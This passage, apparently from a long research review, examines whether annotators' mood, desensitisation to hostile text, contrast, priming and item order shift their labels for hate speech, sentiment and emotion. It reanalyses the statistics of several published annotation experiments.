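The percentages are the chance that the annotator chooses "offensive". Carelessness moves both percentages toward 50%, so the annotator labels the milder comment offensive more often and the nastier one less often. Harshness raises both percentages. Studies of accuracy are about carelessness, whereas the worry about mood in hate speech labels is mostly about harshness.

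Qiu and colleagues have published their workers' answers, so someone could check whether workers in an unpleasant mood were more likely to mark reviews as negative. But only about 34 of the 150 people who judged reviews would have been in an unpleasant mood, so a small difference would be hard to detect.

Workers in these studies also gave their opinions of the tasks, which have no right answer. Qiu's workers rated how demanding the sentiment task was with the polite chat program, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those in an unpleasant mood gave it 54.9, and those in a pleasant mood gave it 43.3. Workers in a bad mood rated naming animals with the brisk program 3.8 out of 7 for engagement, while the others rated it 5.1. *Revealing the role of user moods in struggling search tasks* (2019) similarly reports that people in an unpleasant mood found web searches more difficult.

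All of these judgements lean in the same direction as the worker's mood, as we would expect if people treat their feelings as information about the task. But the work may really have been more tiring for people who were already tense or bored, and some people give gloomy answers to every question, including the one about their mood. Judging one's own effort is also very different from judging a stranger's comment.

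### Harmful-language datasets without mood

A more direct test would need a dataset of offensive or hateful text whose annotators recorded their mood as they labelled. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed four prominent English datasets of such text to find out which annotators judge which comments differently. These datasets record things such as age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics and moral values, most of which hardly change from one week to the next, but they do not record mood. They also do not record which batch an item belonged to, which would help researchers find labels from the same sitting.

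In two of the datasets, none of the recorded characteristics had a clear effect by itself after adjusting for each annotator's general strictness. In a third, the annotator's opinions about the individual comment mattered most consistently, namely whether they were fine with seeing it and whether they thought it should be removed. A bad mood could shift both opinions and the toxicity rating in the same direction, but so could a nasty comment, and the two effects can't be separated in these data.

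Maurer and colleagues give mood and short distractions as examples of influences that "may not be practically and reliably measurable". Measuring mood looks practical, since each of Qiu's 600 workers reported theirs by choosing a picture, but measuring it reliably is harder. Qiu's team list the truthfulness of these reports as a threat to their findings, and a worker who hopes to be paid has little reason to admit to being irritated.

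Some existing datasets have enough annotators to detect a small difference between moods. Suppose that people in a bad mood differ from people in a good one by a d of 0.11, the average effect of induced disgust. With the mix of moods that Qiu's team found, and one score per person, a study would need about 3,700 annotators for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two of the four datasets had more than that even after Maurer's team filtered them (4,309 and 10,958). Researchers could have detected a correlation of this size by asking about mood in either dataset. To find out whether mood caused it, they would need random assignment or, at the least, a comparison of each annotator's labels in good and bad moods.

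## What reading hostile text does to the reader's next judgement

The comments in a batch may themselves put an annotator in a bad mood. Everyone who labels the batch reads the same abuse, so their judgements could shift together, whereas a quarrel at home affects only one annotator. Disgust at a comment is integral affect while the annotator judges that comment, and it becomes incidental affect if it lingers into the next judgement.

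Hostile text affects a later judgement through mood only if reading it changes the annotator's mood and that mood changes the judgement. Reading can also affect later judgements in ways that don't depend on mood, and much of the evidence concerns those effects.

### Whether reading changes mood

Reading a few paragraphs of text can change how people say they feel. The online experiment in *Plain Texts as an Online Mood-Induction Procedure* compared six short texts, written to induce a good or a bad mood, with two control groups. Participants' answers to a single question about their mood moved in the intended direction, and a bad mood was easier to induce than a good one.

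People may report the mood they think a text should produce, so the experiment also included two less direct measures. Participants rated how pleasant various words were and estimated how likely various bad life events were. Ratings of uncommon words seemed to reflect the induced mood, but the estimates did not. Uncommon words evoke little feeling of their own, so incidental affect should influence their ratings most.

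Online comments are closer to what annotators read. For *Emotionally Toned Online Discussions Evoke Subjectively Experienced Emotional Responses*, Syrjämäki, Ilves and colleagues wrote news stories about abortion, immigration and cannabis, each followed by five comments. The comments had three versions with similar factual content. The negative version contained swearing and hostile phrases, and the positive one was very courteous. After each thread, participants rated how they had felt while reading it, from −4 (unpleasant) to +4 (pleasant). The table shows the differences in points, with effect sizes in brackets. For the first two experiments, the effect size is a version of d, calculated by dividing the average difference by how much that difference varied between people.

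| Comparison | Experiment 1 (36 people) | Experiment 2 (23 people) | Experiment 3 (94 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | 1.9 (d = 1.07) | 1.2 (d = 0.58) | 1.3 (partial η² = .27) |
| Neutral minus negative | 1.1 (d = 0.60) | 0.3 (d = 0.14) | not tested |
| Positive minus neutral | 0.8 (d = 0.4) | 1.0 (d = 0.62) | not tested |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 0.3 in the second experiment. In the first and third experiments, participants also felt more worked up while reading negative threads than positive ones. The comparison with neutral threads matters most for annotation, because the alternative to a hateful batch is usually an ordinary batch rather than an unusually polite one. Only one of the two experiments that compared negative and neutral threads gave a clear result for that comparison.

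In the third experiment, participants labelled the tone of every message in one of their threads as negative, neutral or positive. Syrjämäki and colleagues expected this to dampen the emotional reaction, but found no evidence that it did. Annotators do a similar task all day, so labelling probably does little to dampen their reactions.

These ratings measure the feeling during reading, which is integral affect, and don't show that it was still there a minute later. An experiment by Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*, gives better evidence that the feeling can last. They measured the mood of 181 gay Poles before and after playing them recordings that contained homophobic language. Mood fell by a similar amount whether the researchers presented the language as hate speech or as gay people's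 own playful use of a slur. However, the participants belonged to the group under attack and heard the words instead of reading them.

Annotators in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) likewise said that toxic content distressed them and that mixing in positive content relieved some of the strain.

### Hateful comments and desensitisation

In the experiments that have tested this most directly, people who had read hateful comments found the next one less offensive. We would expect them to find it more offensive if hostile text lowers mood and a low mood makes people harsher.

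Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, ran two surveys and one experiment in Poland. Desensitisation means reacting less strongly to something after meeting it repeatedly. In the surveys, 1,007 adults and 682 teenagers reported how often they came across hate speech and rated how offensive they found several hateful statements. Those who came across it more often rated the statements as less offensive. This is weak evidence that exposure caused the lower ratings, since people who don't mind hate speech may spend more time where it is common. The result also concerns a stable difference between people, which belongs to the annotator term of the additive model.

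Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance* describes an experiment in which students judged the design and readability of five pages from discussion forums. Each page had five comments, and for half the students one of the five was hateful. All the students then rated, from 1 to 7, how offensive they found 15 statements disparaging various groups. Those who had seen the hateful comments rated the statements significantly less offensive.

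Only 39 students saw the hateful comments and 36 saw harmless ones, so the true effect could easily be smaller than the observed one. The students may also have rated comments that the first group had already read, as The Journalist's Resource's *Hate speech breeds hate, says new research* (2017) reports. If so, part of the effect may come from reading the same comments twice.

Puchała's team found a similar result with new recordings and more people. They told 489 heterosexual Poles that the study was testing software for cleaning up audio. Some heard neutral statements about gay people, and others heard an anti-gay slur. All then rated how offensive they found new hateful recordings. Conservative and moderate participants who had heard the slur in a recording supposedly from a pride parade rated the new recordings less offensive than those who had heard neutral statements. The difference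 was not significant among liberals. A second experiment with 242 conservatives again found lower ratings after the slur.

Mood dropped among gay participants, while offensiveness ratings dropped among heterosexual participants, so these experiments do not show how a lowered mood affects ratings. They suggest that the same batch could upset one annotator and make another more lenient, and adding up everyone's labels would then hide both effects.

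"Desensitisation" is also partly a label for the result, because Soral's team measured sensitivity by the offensiveness ratings. A lower rating could mean that the reader's emotional reaction had weakened, but it could also be a contrast effect. Some readers may also have taken the earlier comments as a sign that other people find such language acceptable.

### Reading the same thing twice

In several experiments, people judged wrongdoing as slightly less unethical when they had read about it before. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted 607 people news headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, for 15 days. On the sixteenth day, participants rated how unethical the wrongdoing was, giving 79.4 out of 100 for headlines they had already received and 80.9 for new ones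 (d = 0.12). Reduced anger explained more of this difference than a feeling that the behaviour was normal. Two further experiments in *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, with 1,003 and 807 participants, found differences of 1.9 and 3.1 points.

These effects are small but well established, and they would apply to an annotator who keeps seeing copies of one viral post. They are weaker evidence about a batch of different posts, because each participant rated repeated and new headlines in the same sitting. If reading about wrongdoing had made participants more tolerant of wrongdoing in general, their ratings of both kinds of headline would have fallen together, and comparing the two would not have revealed the change.

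In *When Hatred Becomes Mundane*, Langenkamp used the same design with offensive statements and workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers did not rate repeated statements as less offensive than new ones, but they rated statements shown early in the session as more offensive than those shown later. The order was random, so the decline can't simply be due to milder statements coming later. General desensitisation would produce this decline, but so might fatigue, and Langenkamp had not planned this analysis as the main test.

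Repetition also affects professionals' judgements of whether something is true. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested 199 content moderators, most of them in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. Later they judged 48.5% of those headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of headlines they had not seen.

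In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them, and this protected them from the effect for false headlines. In the hate speech experiments, Soral's students were judging page design when they read the hateful comments, and Puchała's participants were judging audio software. An annotator, by contrast, judges how offensive each comment is while reading it. If this protects annotators as rating accuracy protected the moderators, they may be less affected by what they have read than Soral's and Puchała's participants were.

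### An ordinary news article

Annotators also read things before they start work, and most of it is less crude than a slur. In a 2026 experiment, Müller, Ludwig and Freudenthaler, in *Priming Effects of Emotion-Based Group Stigmatization in the News*, gave each of 2,139 people in Germany one of 638 real news articles that mentioned Turks or Greeks. They had scored every article by whether the words near the group's name suggested fear (such as "crime") or admiration (such as "successful"). They then measured six outcomes:

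| Outcome | Effect of an article closer to admiration |
|---|---|
| Traits ascribed to the group, such as warmth or competence | slightly more favourable |
| Admiration for the group | marginally higher |
| Fear of the group | none detected |
| General feeling towards the group | none detected |
| Automatic associations, measured by reaction time | none detected |
| Willingness to approach or learn about the group | none detected |

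The effect on traits was 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 101 for each unit of the article's score. Müller and colleagues call this nontrivial, but people's answers had a standard deviation of 21.6 points, so the effect was about 0.03 standard deviations. They had set a tenth of a standard deviation as the smallest effect worth caring about. They also used 89% intervals, which are narrower than usual. If six independent outcomes were all unaffected, the chance that at least one such interval excluded zero in the predicted direction would still be nearly 30%.

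Reading one routine article that mentions a group therefore seems unlikely to change how somebody labels a comment about that group. But the experiment did not test alarming news or weeks of similar coverage, and participants gave their opinion of a group instead of judging another text.

### When clear cases become rare or common

The number of hateful posts in a batch could matter even if no single post has much effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 students to act as ethics reviewers and approve or reject 240 short proposals for experiments. Other people had already rated the proposals, so the researchers knew which were clearly unethical and which were ambiguous. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

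For half the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at about a third. For the other half, it fell in steps after the 96th proposal to about 4%. The students who saw fewer unethical proposals began to reject more ambiguous proposals, while those who saw a constant share did not. The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether faces were threatening. As the share of threatening faces fell from 50% to 6%, students began to see neutral faces as threats.

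Mood is a poor explanation for this. Students who read fewer repulsive proposals had less to upset them, so a mood effect should have made them milder, but they became harsher. Students who saw a constant mix read about 80 unethical proposals, yet they treated ambiguous ones the same way at the end as at the start. A steadily worsening mood should have made them harsher, and steady desensitisation should have made them more lenient. The two effects could have cancelled out, or most of the change could have come within the first few dozen proposals, but the simplest explanation is that students judged each proposal against the others they had seen recently.

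Levari and colleagues tested what happens when examples become more common only with coloured dots. In an experiment with 22 students, those who saw blue dots rise from 6% to 50% of the total became less likely to call a bluish-purple dot blue, while those who saw a constant mix did not. By analogy, an annotator who meets more and more hateful posts should label fewer borderline ones as hateful. Judging dots is very different from judging insults, but the opposite effect, in which people apply a label more readily as examples become rarer, appeared in judgements of both dots and research ethics. With dots, this effect persisted despite a warning, an instruction to be consistent and a payment for following that instruction.

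### Rival predictions for a borderline comment

Suppose an annotator labels eight hateful posts and then the comment from the start, "Well, what did you expect from people like them?", which has an item term of 4.8. The annotator then labels six friendly posts, followed by a different comment whose item term is also 4.8. Assume that any influence from earlier posts moves the score up or down by 0.4 points, and that occasion noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, as before.

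- *Bad mood*: the hateful posts leave the annotator feeling low, which makes the first borderline comment seem worse. Moods last for minutes at least, so the second comment probably seems worse too.
- *Affective priming*: the hateful posts bring hostile meanings to mind, so the first comment seems worse. The friendly posts then bring kinder meanings to mind, so the second seems milder.
- *Desensitisation*: the annotator's reaction to hostility has weakened, so the first comment seems milder. A few friendly posts are unlikely to restore the reaction, so the second seems milder as well.
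- *Contrast*: the first comment looks mild next to the hateful posts, and the second looks nasty next to the friendly ones.

The table gives the chance that the annotator chooses "offensive". The size of the shift is invented.

| Account | First comment, after hateful posts | Second comment, after friendly posts |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | 34% | 34% |
| Bad mood | 66% | 66% |
| Affective priming | 66% | 12% |
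| Desensitisation | 12% | 12% |
| Contrast | 12% | 66% |

The first comment separates mood and priming from desensitisation and contrast, but separating all four requires the second comment too. Researchers could test this in an experiment by randomising the order of the two comments and giving a control group neutral posts instead of the hateful and friendly ones. Without the control group, they could mistake fatigue for desensitisation, because a tired annotator may click "not offensive" more and more often.

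The second comment would also make it possible to detect effects that cancel out. If a bad mood added 0.4 and contrast subtracted 0.4, the annotator would mark the first comment as offensive 34% of the time, the same as if earlier posts had no influence. After the friendly posts, the two effects would together raise the figure to 88%.

Soral's and Puchała's experiments tested only the equivalent of the first comment. Their results favour desensitisation or contrast over mood and priming, and Levari's results with ethics reviewers make contrast somewhat more likely. Mood might also matter less here than after a quarrel at home, because an annotator who has just read eight hateful posts knows why they feel bad and can discount the feeling.

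Researchers have found that annotators apply the label "hate speech" less often as they work through a batch of tweets. Desensitisation, contrast and fatigue could each produce that decline, so the decline alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

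## Tweets labelled for hate speech in batches of fifty

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, measured this decline in 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets. They studied whether an annotator's judgement shifts enough to change the label, which is the last step before labels are combined. They did not measure mood, so they can't say whether it contributed to the shift.

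The 908 annotators lived in the United States and worked through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. The tweets were randomly divided into 60 batches of 50 and shuffled within each batch. Each annotator labelled one batch, and 15 annotators labelled each batch, three in each of five versions of the task. All 15 saw the tweets in the same order, which makes the results much harder to interpret.

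Kern, Eckman and colleagues had collected these labels for *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), an experiment on screen layout. Their tutorial defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members. It defined offensive language as highly offensive language that did not meet the definition of hate speech, though a tweet could contain both.

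### A small decline

Beck and colleagues fitted a linear probability model, which draws a straight line through yes-or-no answers:

label = a + b × position + error

The label is 1 if the annotator applied it and 0 if not, and the tweet's position in the batch runs from 1 to 50. The slope b is the change in the probability of the label with each further tweet. It was −0.00057 for hate speech and −0.00090 for offensive language. Annotators were therefore about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hate speech than the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Across all positions, they applied the hate speech label about 30% of the time and the offensive language label about 56% of the time.

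If annotators' scores follow a bell curve, these declines are shifts of about 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, close to the average effect of induced disgust on moral judgement. The declines would probably be smaller in an ordinary dataset, which would have fewer borderline tweets. Kern and colleagues deliberately chose many tweets that three earlier annotators had disagreed about, and about 64% of the sample had split votes.

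The next table gives the results for each version of the task. The changes are in percentage points from the first tweet to the fiftieth, calculated from the published slopes.

| Version of the task | Labelled hate speech | Change | Labelled offensive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | −1.9 | 51.6% | −5.9 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | −1.5 | 58.8% | −5.3 |
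| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | −3.4 | 58.5% | −6.8 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | −1.5 | 54.4% | −0.8 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | −5.8 | 59.0% | −3.2 |

All ten changes are negative, but they aren't independent evidence of a decline, because the five groups labelled the same tweets in the same positions. If milder tweets came late in the batches, every group would show a decline even if nobody's judgement had changed. The differences between versions can't come from the tweets, but they may be noise, since each change has a published standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

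### Three thousand tweets, not 44,550

A standard error is the typical size of the error that chance produces in an estimate. By the usual 5% standard, a slope is significant if it is about twice its standard error or more. Beck and colleagues report standard errors of 0.00015 for hate speech and 0.00016 for offensive language. If every label were independent, the formula would be:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)) / (√N × s)

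Here p is the share of tweets with the label, N is the number of labels, and s is the standard deviation of the positions, which is 14.4 for the numbers 1 to 50. The formula gives 0.458 / (211 × 14.4), or 0.00015, for hate speech and 0.00016 for offensive language. Both match the published figures, so the models seem to have treated each tweet's 15 labels as independent observations.

The 15 labels of a tweet are not independent, because most annotators will flag a crude threat and few will flag a friendly greeting. If the labels have an average correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.4, or 6.6, and the standard errors are multiplied by its square root, about 2.6. The table shows each slope divided by its enlarged standard error for several assumed correlations.

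| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Hate speech slope, in standard errors | Offensive language slope, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

At 0.4, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.9 points, in either direction, between the first and last tweets for hate speech. The observed gap of 2.8 points is not much larger.

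This calculation is an illustration, not a reanalysis, but 0.4 is a plausible value. Kern and colleagues compared the majority label of each version's three annotators across versions. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. Single labels agree less than majority labels, so 0.4 seems about right for hate speech and perhaps a little low for offensive language.

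Beck and colleagues also adjusted for the annotator, the version of the task and the batch, one at a time, and the slopes barely changed. But none of these adjustments removes differences between tweets in the same batch, and the researchers couldn't adjust for the tweet itself because each tweet had only one position. They warn that a failure of randomisation could have produced the slopes. Chance could also have produced them even if the randomisation was sound.

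The public dataset, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, could settle much of this. It identifies the tweet and the annotator behind every label and gives the tweet's place in the batch, so anyone could calculate standard errors that allow for repeated labels of one tweet. It also includes the votes of the three earlier annotators, which would show whether the tweets late in the batch had already seemed milder to other people.

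Later work has not reported either check. In the dissertation *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) repeats the finding and calls the effect small. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalysed labels from the same experiment by screen layout but not by position. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for variation in labels, leaves order effects to future work. Maurer and colleagues list item order among the influences they did not account for.

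Two versions of the task allow a check on the decline within a batch that does not depend on which tweets came late. In both, annotators went through all 50 tweets twice, answering one question each time, and the order of the questions was random. Annotators called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. If the decline within a batch had continued, 50 further judgements would have lowered the two rates by about 4.5 and 2.9 points. The actual differences were 4.6 and 1.7 points.

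That makes a real decline more believable, at least for offensive language. But by the second pass, annotators had already read every tweet and answered a different question about it. The tweets may have seemed less offensive because they were familiar, as happened with repeated headlines about corporate wrongdoing.

### Why labels might decline

Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom as the explanation. Carelessness alone can't explain it, because random answers would have raised the hate speech rate from 30% towards 50%. Fatigue would have to make annotators more likely to answer "no". Clicking through screens can't have been the main thing that tired them, because annotators who saw both labels on one screen had half as many screens as the others, and their "offensive" labels declined at least as much. They may still have been tired of reading tweets.

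Growing skill could produce the same slope. The tutorial included a warning that a tweet can repeat a hateful term to criticise it, without being hate speech. An annotator who flags every slur at first and gradually learns this distinction will apply the label less often. The later labels would then be better, whereas fatigue would make them worse.

Desensitisation is one explanation for the results of Soral's and Puchała's experiments. It also fits the direction of the change here, because these annotators read batches in which more than half the labels were "offensive".

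Contrast with the previous tweet doesn't explain a steady decline well, because in a random order the fortieth tweet is no more likely than the tenth to follow something vile. Contrast with a general standard could explain it. Annotators would arrive with an everyday sense of how rude tweets are, find this batch far ruder, and adjust. Most of the decline should then come early in the batch, but a straight-line fit can't distinguish that pattern from a gradual decline.

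The rates fell in all ten comparisons. They should have risen if reading abuse put annotators in a bad mood and the mood made them harsher, so either that effect was weak or something else outweighed it.

The dataset records whether annotators found the task boring, depressing or offensive. Researchers could test whether labels declined more steeply among annotators who called it depressing than among others who labelled the same batch. Both groups saw the same tweets in the same order, so chance effects of the order would cancel out. However, annotators gave these opinions after finishing, and finding a task depressing is not the same as being in a low mood while doing it.

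### The 2022 experiment

Some of the same researchers had earlier found signs of a much larger order effect. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which annotators labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Slides titled *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) give preliminary results from 1,007 annotators, who each labelled 20 tweets. They called moderately hateful tweets hate speech 51% of the time after a less hateful tweet, but 33% of the time after a more hateful one.

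This is a contrast effect of 18 points, more than six times the decline in hate speech labels across a whole batch of 50. The slides give no margin of error, and the result is based on very few tweets, so the true effect could be much smaller. Even an effect this large is compatible with the small decline, because a strong influence from one tweet to the next would push some labels up and others down, leaving almost no trend across a randomly ordered batch.

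The order of the questions also affected the labels. Kern and colleagues report that annotators in this experiment labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when the question about offensive language came first. When both questions were on one screen, the rate was 41.3%.

Part of that gap may come from annotators avoiding extra work. When the question about offensive language came first, only a "yes" led to a second question. In that order, annotators gave 73.1% of tweets one label or the other, compared with 82.0% when hate speech came first. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, describe the same habit in surveys, where people learn to answer "no" if "yes" leads to more questions. Avoiding follow-up questions can't explain the decline in the batches of 50, at least in the four versions with separate questions, because those annotators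 answered both questions whatever they said first.

### Screen layout and trained models

In the batches of 50, layout changed the labels more than position did. Across the five versions, the rate of hate speech labels varied by 6.7 points and the rate of offensive labels by 7.4. Standard deviations allow a fairer comparison. Reiter and colleagues report 2.7 points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language across versions, while the published slopes imply only 0.8 and 1.3 points across the 50 positions.

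Kern and colleagues also tested whether these differences affect models trained on the labels. They trained BERT, a language model that developers often use to classify text, on the labels from each version, and repeated the training ten times. They then tested the models on 750 other tweets with labels from all five versions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it.

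| Labels used for training | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The differences are modest, and no layout was best overall, since the one that gave the best models for offensive language gave the worst for hate speech. Models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from the others. Labels of offensive language were harder to predict when annotators had given them on a second pass through the tweets, possibly, Kern and colleagues suggest, because of fatigue. They did not train separate models on early and late labels, so the effect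 of position on a trained model is unknown, though it is probably smaller than the effect of layout.

Labels can depend on neighbouring items even when no person assigns them. Reiter and colleagues had seven large language models label the same 3,000 tweets. When a prompt contained six tweets instead of one, the models labelled tweets as offensive 5.9 percentage points less often on average. Grouping the tweets raised the rate of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four.

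### Later studies of labels in sequence

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked for similar changes in other tasks, but none described here repeats the tweet experiment with a different order for each annotator.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches. Their runs of identical labels grew from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh. The increase was clear in only two of the three annotators, and agreement fell most steeply in the batches where their long runs became more common. This looks like fatigue, but a change in the texts could also lengthen runs. Three equally common labels in random order give an average run of 1.5, and the average rises to 1.8 if one label makes up 60% and the others 20% each.

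Averages can also hide opposite changes in different people. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each sorted 200 pictures into ten categories. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures, then declined sharply. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. These people are not typical, because the study selected them for their clear changes in accuracy. Still, their results suggest that skill and fatigue can both affect accuracy within one session.

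In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether examples of antithesis in research papers were annoying. The items came in random order. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items. The other's was flat within each of two batches, but for items from recent papers it rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The annotators had labelled the batches on different days, so the annotator's mood may have changed. The researchers had also analysed the first batch before the second was labelled, which may have made the annotator more alert to antithesis.

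*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, while scoring texts for subjectivity, noticed giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. This is a contrast effect, and looking for a trend across the whole batch would probably not reveal it. Detecting it requires comparing each label with the items just before it.

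## Emotion ratings of faces and voices that follow the previous item

Researchers studying emotion have tested most closely whether one item changes the judgement of the next. They can create a neutral face and choose which faces come before it, which is harder to do with a borderline insult. Their experiments do not test whether the effect comes from a change in the annotator's mood.

### Neutral faces after happy and angry ones

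In *Unintentional affective priming during labeling may bias labels*, Shen, Lapedriza and Picard (2019) started with photographs of actors with happy, sad, angry or neutral expressions. They used an image-generating model to blend the expressions into seven steps from sad or angry to happy. Mechanical Turk workers then labelled the faces on a seven-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, in sets of 36 or 40 with a 30-second break between sets.

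In the first experiment, 49 annotators each labelled two sets, one in an order that many of them shared and one in one of five shuffled orders. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.250 for the shared order and 0.219 for the shuffled orders. Agreement should be higher for the shared order if earlier faces influence judgements, because people who see the same order are influenced in the same way. But the gap is small, and Shen and colleagues report no significance test for it. They found no significant difference between the orders in how widely the answers for each face were spread. Even if the gap in kappa is real, it doesn't necessarily mean the labels are better, because a shared shift in judgements can also raise agreement.

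The second experiment counted how many positive or negative faces in a row came just before each neutral face in shuffled sets. In the first ordering, annotators gave neutral faces higher labels after longer positive runs (r = 0.194). Across ten orderings of two sets, the correlation ranged from −0.19 to 0.33, and the four significant correlations were all positive. All five correlations were positive in one set, but three of the five were negative in the other.

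The correlations probably vary so much because the "neutral" faces were not equally neutral, with average labels ranging from 3.42 to 4.92. Within one ordering, each face always follows the same run, so chance differences between faces can produce a correlation, as with the tweets in a fixed order. Shen and colleagues also compared labels for the same face across orderings, which avoids this problem, but they had only 15 to 25 labels per face and found no significant effect.

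They designed the third experiment to fix this. Some annotators saw a given neutral face after two, three or four positive faces, and others saw it after the same number of negative ones. The table shows which condition gave the higher average label.

| Length of run | Higher after positive faces | No difference | Higher after negative faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% of neutral faces | 12% | 31% |
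| 3 | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| 4 | 58% | 4% | 38% |

More faces moved towards the preceding run than away from it, as affective priming predicts. With about ten labels per condition, no single face's shift was significant after correction for multiple tests. The percentages fit totals of 42, 30 and 24 faces, which would mean that 53 faces moved towards the run and 35 away. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Some faces moved away from the run at all three lengths, which looks like a contrast effect that depends on the face.

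Shen and colleagues also found that the label for a neutral face correlated with the label the annotator had just given (r between 0.06 and 0.13). An annotator who gives everyone high labels will produce the same correlation, so this is weaker evidence of priming than it seems. Their conclusion that affective priming dominates emotion annotation goes further than these results support.

Annotators reported their mood before each set, on the same seven-point scale they used for the faces, but the paper reports no analysis of the answers. Shen and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which Bouhuys and colleagues used music to make people feel elated or depressed. Those who felt more depressed saw more sadness in faces. Shen's data could show whether ordinary moods have a similar effect on labels.

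### Prime bias in podcast speech

A much larger dataset shows the same general pattern. The MSP-Podcast corpus contains short clips of speech that people have scored from 1 to 7 for valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong). Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effect of Affective Priming on Emotional Annotations*, analysed 853,097 annotations from 68,385 sessions. They ended a session whenever a rater paused for more than 15 minutes. For each annotation they calculated a prime bias:

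prime bias = this rater's score − average score from the other raters of the same sentence

If one rater rates a sentence 2 for valence and the others rate it 5, 6, 4 and 5, the others average 5.0, so the first rater's prime bias is −3.0.

Martinez-Lucas and colleagues then looked at the scores each rater had given in the previous two minutes. Raters who had given only 1s and 2s tended to score the next sentence lower than other people did. Those who had given only 6s and 7s tended to score it higher, and those who had given only middling scores differed little from the others. The most recent score mattered most, and the bias was larger when the scores before it were the same.

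To estimate how much priming had affected a finished label, they calculated the average prime bias that followed each pattern of up to three earlier scores. They then looked up the pattern for every rater of a sentence and averaged the results. The published example has five raters:

| Rater's previous valence scores, latest last | Average prime bias after that pattern |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | −0.749 |
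| None in the past two minutes | 0 |
| 4, 6 | 0.104 |
| 3 | −0.166 |
| 1, 7, 7 | −0.001 |

The five values add up to −0.812, and their average, −0.162, is the sentence's estimated bias. The first rater's own prime bias for this sentence was −3.0, but the calculation uses −0.749, the average for everyone who had just given scores of 1, 1 and 2. It does not directly use the scores that people gave this sentence.

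The estimated valence bias in the finished labels was very small for most sentences (below 0.25 points for 87% of them), partly because different raters had heard different clips beforehand.

### Priming or a habit of scoring low

These results could also reflect raters' general tendencies to score high or low. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues defined priming by the rater's own earlier scores, so a rater who scores almost everything low will seem to have been primed by negative speech.

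Suppose earlier sentences have no influence on ratings. Of 100 raters, 90 give a 1 or a 2 to 10% of sentences, and the other 10 give a 1 or a 2 to half of them. Each of the 90 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving four such scores in a row, while each of the other 10 has a 1 in 16 chance. Those 10 low scorers would then produce nearly 99% of all runs of four low scores. Their next score would usually be lower than other people's because they score low in general, but it would look like priming.

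The near-zero bias after a gap of more than two minutes doesn't rule this out or show that priming wears off. The prime biases for any one sentence always add up to zero. In the example with scores of 2, 5, 6, 4 and 5, they are −3.0, 0.75, 2.0, −0.5 and 0.75. Any broad mixture of raters will therefore average close to zero, including the people who have just started or resumed work. A better test would take raters who gave a run of low scores before a break and check whether their bias disappeared after it.

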